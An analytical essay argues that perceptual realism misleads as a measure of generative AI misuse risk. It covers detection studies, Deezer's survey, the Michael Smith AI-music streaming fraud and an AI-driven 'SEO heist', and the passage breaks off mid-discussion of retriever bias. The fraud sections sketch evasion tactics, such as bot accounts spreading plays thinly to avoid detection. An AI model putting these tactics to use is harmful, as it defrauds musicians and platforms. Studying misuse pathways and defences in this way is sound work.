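# Perceptual realism as a measure of generative AI misuse risk, and what to measure instead

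## What realism tests measure and what a misuse evaluation needs to know

Generative models are programs that produce images, speech, music, video or text on request. People can use the output for fraud, spam and impersonation, and a common measure of a model's danger has been how real its output looks or sounds. Perceptual realism is how often, or how strongly, people take generated output for the work or likeness of a real person or for a record of a real event. Researchers have measured it in dozens of experiments. On average, people do slightly better than chance at telling generated items from real ones, and sometimes no better.

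A misuse evaluation estimates how much harm people could do with a model. It needs facts that a realism test doesn't supply: who or what receives the output, what has to happen before money is transferred or someone gets hurt, and what the misuser could have done without the model.

### How researchers measure realism

In the simplest method, listeners or viewers rate each item on a scale and the researcher averages the ratings. Speech engineers call this average a mean opinion score and usually use a five-point scale from bad to excellent. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a slider from 0 to 100 and asked how real each voice sounded. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will average 3, but that is not a useful baseline for realism, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score the same people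 give to real recordings. Many opinion scores also measure quality rather than whether a voice seems human or synthetic, so a clean synthetic voice can outscore a real person on a bad phone line.

In a forced choice between items, the participant hears or sees one real item and one generated item, and picks the generated one. Guessing succeeds half the time, or a third of the time when one item among three is generated. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test with songs in *Echoes of Humanity*, but they also let listeners answer "both", "neither" or "can't say". Their 50% benchmark therefore applies only to the 57% of answers that named a single song.

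The commonest design in recent work is real-or-fake labelling, one item at a time. Here the chance level is 50% if half the items are generated, though the figure hides something. Suppose a viewer calls real items real with probability *r*, and calls generated items real with probability *g*. With equal numbers of each, expected accuracy is

½ [*r* + (1 − *g*)].

A viewer who can't tell real items from fakes calls both "real" equally often (*r* = *g*) and scores 50% accuracy, however trusting or suspicious they are. If that viewer says "real" 80% of the time, they get 80% of the real items right and 20% of the fakes. A score below 50% on the fakes alone therefore doesn't show that the fakes are more convincing than real items. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers labelled only 43% of text-to-video clips correctly. They took the other 57%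 for real, but they took 64% of the real footage for real.

In a pilot, Lavan and colleagues compared two rating scales with a human-or-AI choice and found correlations above 0.7, high enough for them to treat the three as largely interchangeable. But results can depend heavily on which kind of realism the question tests, since a clone can be a good likeness of a speaker and still sound somewhat artificial. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers and set two tasks. When people heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker and judged whether both were the same person, they said yes about 80% of the time. When a different group labelled single clips as real or AI-generated, they caught about 60% of the clones.

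### How well people do

The best-known result is about faces. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, matched 400 synthetic portraits with 400 photographs by age, race, gender and overall appearance. The synthetic portraits came from StyleGAN2, which newer generators have long since overtaken. 315 paid respondents viewed images one at a time and labelled 48.2% correctly. Another 219, who were trained on common flaws and given feedback after every image, labelled 59.0% correctly. A further 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness, and they rated the synthetic ones 7.7% higher on average, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*.

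Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports 86,155 participants and an overall accuracy of 55.54%, with an interval from 48.87 to 62.10. Because that interval includes 50, they concluded that people perform at chance. Estimated accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but this ordering is weak because the audio figure rests on eight results and its interval runs from 38 to 83. The preprint also gives people a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. This is consistent with the overall accuracy if the 39% refers to fakes alone, since viewers who catch 39% of fakes and accept 72% of real items are right 55.5% of the time when they see equal numbers of each.

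*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces only, with 13,197 participants, and reported accuracy of 56.1%, which it described as above chance. The two meta-analyses' estimates differ by only about half a percentage point, yet one was reported as at chance and the other as above chance. In this literature, "at chance" often means that the data could not rule out 50%, so the estimate is a safer guide than the verdict.

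Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly land in the same region, with some spread:

- **Images.** Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, recorded 54% among 165 users of a web test. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that even knowing the face did not rescue people.
- **Voices.** In the labelling task of Barrington and colleagues, listeners got 67.4% of real clips and 60.8% of clones right, or about 64% overall. Lavan and colleagues found that clones can sound as real as human recordings, though not more so.
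- **Music.** Figueiredo and colleagues found 53% on random pairs of songs, no better than guessing, and 66% when the two songs resembled each other.
- **Video.** Sarfraz and colleagues measured 60% overall. The video company Runway tested 1,043 people on five-second clips from its Gen-4.5 model and measured 57.1%.

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with deepfake detection software. On still images of faces, people did no better than chance, while the programs reached up to 97% accuracy, according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026). On video, people were right about two-thirds of the time and the programs did no better than chance. This matters for misuse because the output that fools people is evidently different from the output that fools software.

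*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports counter-evidence. Participants correctly classified 76% of generated images and 74% of photographs, and accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. Because accuracy varies so much between images, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose. Pavão deliberately collected difficult images, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues excluded faces with visible flaws, whereas Runway generated each clip once and kept it. Lavan and colleagues defend screening because someone trying to deceive would also screen. That is a fair argument, but screening takes time, and a misuser who needs ten thousand items may not do it.

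In realism tests, people's accuracy at spotting fakes is near 50% for many images and some music. This is less true of voices and video, and the figure is not a fixed property of any model. Most of these tests warn participants that fakes are present, make about half the items fake, and leave out the sender and the request. A warned viewer is probably harder to fool than an unwarned one. But outside the laboratory, a missing sender or an odd request might reveal the fake, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

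### The 97% that could not tell

In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos had surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and judged whether each one was AI-generated. According to O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* in The Verge, a participant who got any of the three wrong counted as a failure.

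Someone guessing at random on three independent labels has a 1 in 8 chance (½ × ½ × ½) of getting all three right. Among 9,000 people, about 1,125 would pass by guessing. In Deezer's test, 3% passed, or about 270 people, well below chance.

A tendency to answer "human" could produce the 97% figure even if listeners heard no difference between the songs. A listener who hears no difference and calls 80% of songs human has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, chance of passing by labelling all three songs correctly, but labels 40% of the songs correctly on average. Only results for each track could confirm that this is what happened. The figure therefore doesn't show that people heard the AI songs as more human than the human one. It also doesn't show that each song fooled 97% of listeners. If each listener had labelled each song correctly only 3% of the time, independently, the expected number of passes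 in the whole sample would be less than one.

O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and tried them on ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. The sample is very small, but 43% is close to what the lean towards "human" would produce and far from 3%. Several participants also told O'Brien that one track sounded so obviously artificial that they suspected a trick and called it real. The test itself prompted that reaction, which is unlikely on a streaming service.

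The 9,000 listeners heard only three songs, all of them rock. The real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The Independent described the task as picking out the human-made track. If that is right, guessing would succeed 1 time in 3, and a 3% success rate would be far stranger. Deezer was still repeating the 97% figure in October 2026, in a release that also covers the separate problem of fraudulent streams (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

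Runway's headline figure, that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its clips from real video, is constructed similarly. To count as reliable, a participant had to get at least 15 of 20 right. Someone guessing would do that about 2% of the time, and 9.5% of participants did it. But a viewer who is right on 65% of clips on average would also fail about three times in four. With 200 clips and the same standard of significance, that viewer would almost always pass. The 90% figure therefore depends on the length of the test as well as on participants' ability to tell the clips apart.

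### From a realistic output to a harm

Even if realism tests were perfect, an evaluator would still have to connect the score to a loss. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged payment screenshot, which costs a company money when its accounting team accepts the image as proof instead of checking the transaction records. According to the paper, harm depends on the action requested, the authority people attribute to the sender, how fast the image spreads and what checks come before the action.

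A **harm pathway** is the sequence of steps from generating an output to the resulting loss or injury. The **deciding step** is the one that determines whether the attempt succeeds. It can be a person's judgment, a program's check or a simple count.

In an invented case, an online shop refunds $30 for a damaged mug if the customer uploads a photograph of the damage. Nobody opens the photographs. A program checks that a file is attached, checks the age and history of the account, and pays half of one fraudster's claims. The fraudster can buy 200 suitable accounts a month at $4 each and file one claim from each. The fraudster used to pay an assistant $1 to doctor each picture, but an image generator now does it for 5 cents.

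The outcome depends on the program's check of the account. The **pass rate**, the share of attempts that get through a filter, ranking system or automated check, is 50%. **Throughput**, the number of usable attempts a misuser can make in a given time, is 200 a month. **Cost per success**, total spending divided by the number of attempts that achieve their aim, has fallen from $10.00 to $8.10. But the shop still loses $3,000 a month, so the **misuse uplift**, how much more harm a misuser can do with a model than with the tools and labour available without it, is zero. The supply of accounts is the **binding constraint**, the resource or obstacle that currently holds a scheme back, so that easing anything else changes little. Doubling that supply would double the shop's losses, but making the broken mugs more lifelike would not increase them.

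If the shop replaced the program with a clerk who looks at every picture and accepts 20% of the doctored photographs but 45% of the generated ones, monthly losses would be $1,200 with the assistant and $2,700 with the generator. A realism test would have indicated the risk of this $1,500 uplift. The model and its realism score are the same in both cases.

### Why realism came to stand for risk

Realism tests are easy to run. Pavão needed a website, 120 images and volunteers who spent 7.3 seconds on each. An evaluator who wanted to learn the pass rate in the invented shop would need the shop's cooperation or a long run of attempted fraud, and the people who hold such figures have reasons not to publish them.

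Early worries about deepfakes were also largely about belief. Nightingale and Farid thought the greatest threat might be the "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person can dismiss a true recording once anyone can fake one. If the feared harm is a public that no longer knows what to believe, asking people what they believe is a sensible measurement. It works less well for other harms. Their paper opens with a 17-year-old who invented a candidate for Congress, gave the candidate a synthetic face, and got Twitter to verify the account. They then tested whether such a face convinces the average user, but Twitter's verification process granted the checkmark, and a survey of average users can't reveal what that process examined.

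Developers already work towards realism for ordinary commercial reasons. A generative adversarial network, the type of system behind the 2022 faces, consists of a generator and a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones, and training continues until the second network fails. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) reports that Turing-style tests, in which listeners guess whether a person or a machine made a piece, remain among the most common listener evaluations, but warns that they conflate being indistinguishable with being good. Figueiredo and colleagues note that researchers usually count it as a success when people cannot tell a new model's output from human work. Runway ran its test to measure how well its model performed, Drew reports in *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds*. Results that companies collect to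 show quality are then readily available to anyone who wants a measure of danger.

### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to be tested is that realism is often the wrong measure of misuse risk. In many schemes, the step that decides whether the scheme succeeds doesn't involve a person judging whether the output is genuine. In others, the output may already be good enough to convince whoever judges it, so more realism would add little to the risk, while lower cost or higher volume would add a lot.

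The clearest evidence against this claim would be a scheme in which more realistic output brings more successes at the same price and quantity. Frauds that depend on a victim recognising a relative's voice are obvious candidates, and any such case would limit the claim.

Realism could still predict harm without causing it. If the models that fool the most viewers also pass the most software checks and produce usable output most cheaply, a realism test would rank models correctly by misuse risk, and an evaluator with a small budget could defend using it. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that people and programs failed on different material, which gives some reason to doubt that these abilities go together, but their results concern detectors of fake faces, not the whole range of filters that misusers face.

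A scheme may have been impossible until output became realistic enough, in which case realism stopped being the main constraint once some model reached that standard. Evidence that realism makes no difference today would then be compatible with its having mattered greatly a few years ago. Evaluators would also struggle to compare models by realism, because labelling accuracy has little room to fall once it nears 50%, and two models that both reach that level may still differ greatly in price, speed and the volume of fraud they can support.

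## Streaming fraud: songs that only bots played

On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison. Smith had put hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on streaming services, played them with automated accounts and collected the royalties. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), this was the department's first criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleged that the scheme took in more than $10 million. The details in the indictment were never tested at trial, though many come from emails that Smith and his partners wrote.

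Bots accounted for almost all plays of these songs, so how the songs sounded to people was not the main factor in whether the fraud made money.

### A pool divided by counting

Streaming services generally don't pay a fixed price per play. A service sets aside a share of its revenue for a given period and divides this pool among rights holders in proportion to plays. If the pool holds *R* dollars and the service counts *S* plays in total, an artist with *s* plays receives

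*R* × *s* / *S*.

Economists call this the pro-rata rule. In practice, recordings and compositions have separate pools. In the United States, the nonprofit Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) distributes part of the songwriters' money.

Suppose a hypothetical streaming service has a pool of $1 million and 200 million genuine plays, so each play earns half a cent. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake plays, each play earns only 0.476 cents and the fraudster receives $47,619. The service still pays out $1 million, so that money comes entirely from everyone else's share. An artist with 100,000 real plays gets $476 instead of $500 and has no way of knowing why.

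*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. Industry groups disputed this, as did the prosecutors, who wanted a sentence closer to four years. The lawyers had a point about any single musician, since a pool spreads the loss very thinly, but the total loss is no smaller. Under this rule, every dollar Smith received came out of somebody else's share.

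The formula counts every play, whether or not anyone liked the song or even heard it, unless a person or system identifies the play as fake.

### Why Smith ran out of songs

In October 2017, a year before he used any AI music, Smith emailed himself a calculation. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services and ran 20 listener accounts on each, which made 1,040. Each listener account could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock. That gave

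1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day,

and at half a cent each they would earn $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. A single account would bring in roughly $95 a month, far more than a subscription cost.

To set up the accounts, Smith bought email addresses in bulk, invented names to go with them, and paid people in the United States and abroad to register the accounts. He chose family plans because they were cheapest per user. To make the payments look unrelated, he told a corporate debit card company that his made-up subscribers were his employees, and between about 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million of royalties onto its cards. The accounts played music in browser tabs on rented virtual computers, and Smith routed them through different private networks so that they wouldn't all appear to be in his house.

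But the calculation works only if the accounts always have something safe to play. "I can't run the bots without content," Smith wrote in May 2019. An unknown song attracts attention when it suddenly collects a huge number of plays, and he had learned that such songs "come down".

Suppose a fraudster's accounts can make *B* plays a month, the fraudster owns *N* songs, and each song can take *L* plays a month before someone notices. The number of plays that earn money is then the smaller of *B* and *N* × *L*. Smith's 1,040 accounts could make about 19.8 million plays a month. If *L* were 1,000 (an invented figure, since the emails don't include one), a musician with 200 songs could use only 200,000 of those plays, about 1%, and would earn $1,000 a month. Using all of them would take nearly 20,000 songs, and any songs beyond that would earn nothing until the fraudster opened more accounts.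 At certain points Smith had as many as 10,000 active accounts, which would need about 190,000 songs on the same assumption.

So the supply of songs limited the scheme, and Smith first tried to increase it with human music. He used a music publicist's catalogue, then offered to inflate other musicians' play counts for a fee or a share of the royalties. Neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, and by October his bots were streaming AI songs. A contract signed the following February provided for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. The price was $2,000 or 15% of the revenue from the songs, whichever was greater, so within the contract's limits an additional song cost Smith nothing.

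By June 2019 he reported making about $110,000 a month, close to the $99,216 he had projected in 2017. He still asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays further. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. If the "hundreds of thousands" of songs were 400,000, each was played about 10,000 times on average over five years.

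### What the songs had to do

In a March 2019 email, the AI company's chief executive told Smith that they were making not music but "instant music", and added a winking face. The files arrived with long random strings for names, which Smith replaced with randomly generated titles and artists. One alphabetical stretch of the catalogue includes "Zygophyllum", "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing", and the performers included Calm Baseball, Calorie Screams and Camel Edible.

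Prosecutors describe the names as an attempt to make the songs appear to come from real artists. They were a minimal disguise, since a catalogue full of random file names would look odd in any database. But anyone who read 25 of these titles in a row would suspect something, and Smith evidently didn't expect anyone to do that. His accounts played the songs regardless of how they sounded, so no listener had to choose a song, enjoy it or believe in the performer.

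The same document also contains evidence on the other side. In paragraph 24, the US Department of Justice alleges that the AI technology improved over time and that this made the platforms less likely to detect the scheme. Its example is an August 2020 email in which the chief executive told Smith that song quality was 10 to 20 times better and that the system could now generate vocals.

This could work in several ways. An employee at a distributor might sample a suspicious catalogue and let it through if it sounded like ordinary music. Software that looks for duplicates might catch thousands of similar instrumentals but miss a more varied set. Better songs might therefore raise *L*. But the quoted email is from a supplier praising a product to a customer, and it doesn't mention detection. The scheme was already earning $110,000 a month 14 months before the email. Average income does seem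 to have been higher over the whole period: Smith's boast works out at about $195,000 a month, and the sum he forfeited at about $130,000 if he earned all of it after 2018. But if he was also adding accounts and songs over those years, we can't credit the rise to quality alone. Better songs probably helped him last longer, but we can't tell from these figures how much longer.

Most of the warnings Smith received were about plays of his songs. In March 2018, before the AI songs, a distributor told him that one track fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. That October, the distributor said several stores had reported him and that it planned to take down all his releases. In March 2019, a streaming platform concluded that he had committed fraud. He denied everything each time and carried on.

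The MLC stopped paying Smith in the spring of 2023. It had questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Smith's representatives replied that he was the human author and that none of the works were computer-generated. How the songs sounded could have mattered here, because obviously synthetic music would have contradicted that claim. But the MLC had become suspicious because of the size of the catalogue, which AI had made possible, and it withheld the money anyway. Spreading the streams across many songs kept each one from being noticed, but it couldn't hide the total from an organisation that adds up what one person owns. In April 2023, his songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000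 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*.

### What AI added to an old fraud

The bots, false names, payment cards and private networks would all have worked with music made by people, and Smith was already running accounts in 2017. A man from East Jutland, Denmark, used the method with a small catalogue. He inflated the plays of 689 tracks, and in one week 244 of them received 5.5 million plays, mostly from 20 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man*. That is over 22,000 plays per track, and each of those accounts must have started a new track every few seconds. He took about 2 million kroner ($290,000), according to Hypebot (2024). A court sentenced him to 18 months, and an appeal court raised the sentence to 24 months in 2025.

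*How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) gives a similar account of how streaming fraud has changed. Fraudsters used to play a few tracks many times, which was easy to spot. Now they can upload enormous numbers of tracks and play each one a few thousand times, enough to earn royalties without standing out.

AI, then, mainly supplied songs quickly and at a very low price. Smith would have needed more than 300 musicians, each finishing a song a day, to match the maximum in his contract. The misuse uplift is still less than the full $8 million, because without a generator he could have continued on a smaller scale with other people's songs or padded the catalogue with reworked recordings. The Danish court convicted its defendant of copyright infringement as well as data fraud, which suggests that he used reworked recordings. Comparing his $290,000 with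 Smith's millions doesn't isolate the uplift, because the two men differed in how many accounts they ran as well as in their music.

Listeners in 2019 would probably have rated "instant music" poorly, but that rating would have been a bad measure of the generator's value to a fraudster. A generator that made better-sounding songs at the same price and speed would have been somewhat more valuable if prosecutors are right about detection, and about equally valuable if they are not.

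### How much of the fraud uses AI music

We can't tell from one case how common the method is. Deezer publishes the most detailed figures, starting with uploads. It was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 50,000 by that November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*. Wendel reports that by October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of everything delivered on peak days.

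Very few of these tracks get played much, and AI music accounts for only 1–3% of plays on the service. But Deezer (2026) found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue.

These figures are often quoted as a sign that AI is behind streaming fraud, but together they put a ceiling on its share. If AI tracks have 1% of all plays and 85% of those are fake, fraudulent AI plays are 0.85% of the total. If they have 3%, the figure is 2.55%. Dividing each by the 8% of plays that are fraudulent overall gives

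0.85 / 8 ≈ 11% and 2.55 / 8 ≈ 32%.

AI tracks accounted for at most about 11–32% of the detected fraud, and their true share was probably lower because the 85% figure was for the worst month. An AI play was still roughly 12 to 15 times as likely to be fake as any other play, but other music gets so many more plays that it accounted for at least two-thirds of the detected fraud. Some of that fraud doesn't require new songs, because people also buy plays to make an existing track look popular, as Cooke notes.

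The dates don't match exactly, because the 85% and the 8% are for 2025, while Deezer gave the 1–3% range in January 2026 and repeated it in October, after uploads had grown by half. The calculation also covers only what Deezer caught. Fraudsters can spread fake streams thinly over many AI songs to avoid detection, and AI songs that Deezer's software misses would count as human music, so the real proportion could be higher than the ceiling. Deezer also sells this software, which gives it a commercial interest, though not an obvious reason to understate AI's part.

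Dollar estimates are much less precise. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, a 2025 paper on payment rules, cites $300 million a year for all streaming fraud. Morgan Hayduk of Beatdapp, a company that detects such fraud, told McEvoy that the loss was at least a billion dollars and that each percentage point of the market was worth about $200 million. Their conversation began with Deezer's April 2025 estimate that 18% of uploads were AI-generated, but royalties depend on plays, not uploads. At Hayduk's value per point, fraudulent AI plays at the rates above would be worth between $170 million and $510 million a year across the industry if nobody caught any of them.

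### Defences that don't involve listening

Streaming fraud depends on inflated play counts, so services can fight it by changing how plays earn royalties. McEvoy describes a cap at Deezer under which a user's plays beyond the first 1,000 earn royalties at a much lower rate. Smith's accounts, at 636 plays a day each, would have reached that limit on their second day. Spotify has introduced a minimum number of plays that a track must reach before it earns royalties, so a fraudster who spreads plays across too many tracks earns nothing from them.

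A more thorough change would be to divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. Under this user-centric rule, a bot account could never earn back more than its own subscription fee, so the $95 a month that Smith expected from each one would disappear. Fraudsters could still profit from hijacked accounts, because someone else pays the fee. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* looks for rules like this one, which remove the incentive to cheat and so reduce the need for expensive detection.

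*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defends the existing system. Each fake play dilutes the pool and so lowers the value of the next one, until another fake costs more than it earns. A simplified version shows how much comfort to take from this. Let a fraudster with no real listeners pay *c* for each fake play, when a play was worth *v* before the fraud began and the service has *S* genuine plays. Profit is highest at

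*S* × (√(*v*/*c*) − 1)

fake plays. If faking a play costs as much as a play earns, the answer is zero and honesty wins. If it costs half as much, the fraudster does best with 41% as many fakes as there are genuine plays on the entire service. That is a limit, but a distant one. Deezer's 8% for all fraudsters combined suggests that something else, most likely the risk of getting caught, stops them far sooner.

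None of these rules depends on how a song sounds. Deezer's detector does analyse the audio, but it is a program trained to recognise the output of generators such as Suno and Udio, and the blind test that 97% of Deezer's survey participants failed doesn't show what gets past it. Deezer uses the detector mainly to keep AI tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. When Deezer detects fake plays of any music, human or AI, it excludes them from royalties. Removing tracks from recommendations is a weak defence against bots, which can go straight to the songs their owner wants played, but it has more effect on human listeners.

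### The songs that people kept

Some AI music does reach listeners. Deezer reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the company's survey that autumn, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. These were different groups of people, but if their playlists were similar, at least 31% of the survey participants were mistaken.

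This is a separate harm pathway, and it does involve a human listener. Someone who would delete a song that sounded synthetic may keep one that doesn't, and 41% of streaming users in the survey said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Realism harms these listeners by keeping them from acting on that preference. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a switch that removes such tracks from search results. Other listeners may have saved a song because they liked it, or acquired it with somebody else's playlist, without considering who made it. A person with only one AI-generated track among hundreds still counts in the 57%.

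Royalties for AI songs come from the same pool as royalties for human musicians, so human musicians' share shrinks even when real people play the AI songs and the royalties are legitimate. A study cited by Deezer, from the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, estimates that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. The size of the loss will depend on whether people keep playing AI songs, which depends partly on how realistic the songs are and partly on whether people enjoy them. So far, genuine plays of AI songs are a small share of the total on Deezer. In a month when 85% of AI plays were fraudulent, the genuine ones would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. The share may well be higher on services that still recommend AI tracks.

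## Search spam: pages written for ranking systems

Unlike Michael Smith's songs, which could earn royalties without any human listeners, spam pages usually need real visitors, because their publishers earn money when people see advertisements or buy something. But these visitors enter the harm pathway only after several programs have determined which pages they will see.

### From a generated page to an advertising payment

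Search spam is material that people publish mainly to get a high position in search results. Content farms are sites that publish it in bulk and live on the advertising. A spam page has to get through six steps:

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A program writes a page on a topic people search for | The publisher |
| Crawling | The search engine's crawler finds and downloads the page | Software |
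| Indexing | The search engine stores the page or discards it | Software |
| Ranking | The search engine orders the stored pages for each query | Software |
| Visit | Someone sees a title and a short excerpt, and clicks | The reader |
| Payment | An advertising network counts the visit and pays | Software |

A page earns nothing unless readers click on it, and they decide whether to click based on a title and a line or two of text. By the time they can judge the article, the advertisements have loaded. Readers want an answer, and most probably never ask whether a person wrote it.

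Suppose a page costs *c* to produce, a proportion *p* of pages rank well enough to attract visitors, and each of those earns *V*. The publisher makes money when

*p* > *c* / *V*.

Suppose a page that ranks earns its publisher $10. Paying a writer $20 a page loses money even if every page ranks, while a generator that costs 2 cents a page is profitable once more than 1 page in 500 ranks. If 2% of pages rank, each ranking page costs $1,000 with the writer and $1 with the generator. More human-sounding prose would help this publisher only if it raised the share of pages that rank (*p*) or the earnings from each one (*V*).

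### The 2023 "SEO heist"

Search engine optimisation, or SEO, is the work of getting pages to rank in search results. In November 2023 Jake Ward, a marketer, boasted on X that he had used AI to steal traffic from a competitor, Exceljet. David Bruns had run Exceljet, a site about Microsoft Excel, since 2012. Ward's client was Causal, a startup that sells business-planning software, so the aim was presumably to find customers rather than to sell advertising.

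Business Insider's *Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era* (2023) describes how Ward and a business partner downloaded Exceljet's sitemap, the file that lists a site's pages for crawlers. They fed its roughly 1,800 addresses into AI writing tools, which produced articles on the same subjects. The tools had no list of topics that already brought in searchers, and the sitemap supplied one.

The analytics company Ahrefs estimated that Causal's search traffic rose from under 10,000 visits a week in May 2022 to about 200,000 at the start of 2023 and more than 600,000 that October. Ward claimed in a post that Causal got 3.6 million visits over 18 months, and 490,000 a month. These figures conflict, because at 200,000 visits a week from the start of 2023, Causal would have passed 3.6 million by early May. Ward may have counted only the copied articles, or the "weekly" estimates may really be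 monthly, but traffic rose steeply in either case.

Exceljet fell from about 2 million users a month in 2022 to just over 1 million in 2023. Bruns had also been rebuilding the site, and Google had changed its ranking system, so we can't attribute the whole loss to Ward.

Bruns found factual errors in the articles, including a description of an Excel feature that doesn't exist, and Google displayed that description in a box at the top of its results. A test of whether the page seemed human would not have caught this mistake. The text did have to be readable and on topic, because gibberish would presumably have failed with both the ranking software and the visitors. Generators could already produce readable, on-topic text by 2023.

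Causal's traffic then fell from 610,000 visits a week in early October to about 190,000 by mid-December, dropping sharply soon after Ward's post. Patrick Stox of Ahrefs couldn't confirm a penalty, but told Business Insider that almost nothing else would explain such a fall, unless Causal had deleted many of its own pages. Google declined to comment. If it was a penalty, the publicity was the most likely trigger, since the articles read the same in December as in October.

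### A policy on volume and purpose

Ward defended the scheme by saying that cheap human writers had always reworded the top search results, and that an acceptable practice doesn't become unethical when someone does it at scale. Google took nearly the opposite position in March 2024, when it replaced a policy that targeted automation with one on "scaled content abuse". Wordtracker's *Google is rolling out the March 2024 core and spam updates* (2024) explains that the new policy covers unoriginal material produced in bulk to manipulate rankings, regardless of how it was made. The policy can therefore apply to pages written by people, and it doesn't prohibit a single useful page written by a chatbot.

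This means Google does not have to prove who or what wrote a page. It still has to judge the publisher's purpose, which is difficult, but it can at least see volume and copied topics in the data it already holds.

Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from results, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). When Google's staff penalise a site by hand, which the company calls a manual action, the owner receives a notice and can ask for a review. The accompanying spam update ran from 5 to 20 March. Joe Youngblood (2024), an SEO practitioner, noted a report on its second day that an entire website had vanished from the index after a manual action. That September, Google added that a site could also lose its ranking for trying to get around the policies, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam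 Policies* (2024).

Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that by 19 April 2024 users were seeing 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results, compared with the 40% the company had expected. Google measured this itself, and the figure covers poor content of every origin. Spam could still be profitable after a cut of this size. In the example above, the pass rate would fall from 2% to 1.1%, still more than five times what the publisher needs to break even. Removing a whole site does the publisher much more damage, because every page on it stops earning at once.

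### Why new pages and ranking pages differ

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, repeat a prediction that AI-generated content could make up as much as 90% of the web by 2026. Even if that prediction were accurate, we wouldn't know from it how much of that content people see.

If a proportion *a* of new pages are AI-generated, and such a page is *k* times as likely to rank as a human-written one, then the AI share among ranking pages is

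*ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*).

With *a* at 60% and *k* at one quarter, it is 27%. Deezer's figures show the same kind of gap, since AI music makes up a far larger share of uploads than of plays.

Several things probably keep *k* below 1 for web pages. Spam filters remove some bulk material, and established sites have links and a history that a new site lacks. Many pages that rank today are also older than the current generators. Spam can still succeed when *k* is low, because a publisher with a poor pass rate can make more pages and aim them at rare queries that a survey of popular searches would miss.

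### Whether ranking software prefers machine-written text

A retriever is a program that picks out documents for a query. Lexical retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, match words. Neural retrievers turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so they can match meaning even when the words differ.

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether retrievers favour either human-written or LLM-written text. The study used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and ran 300 queries on the abstracts and 7,830 on Wikipedia. Since each rewrite had the same meaning as its original, an unbiased retriever should have ranked the human and LLM versions first about equally often.

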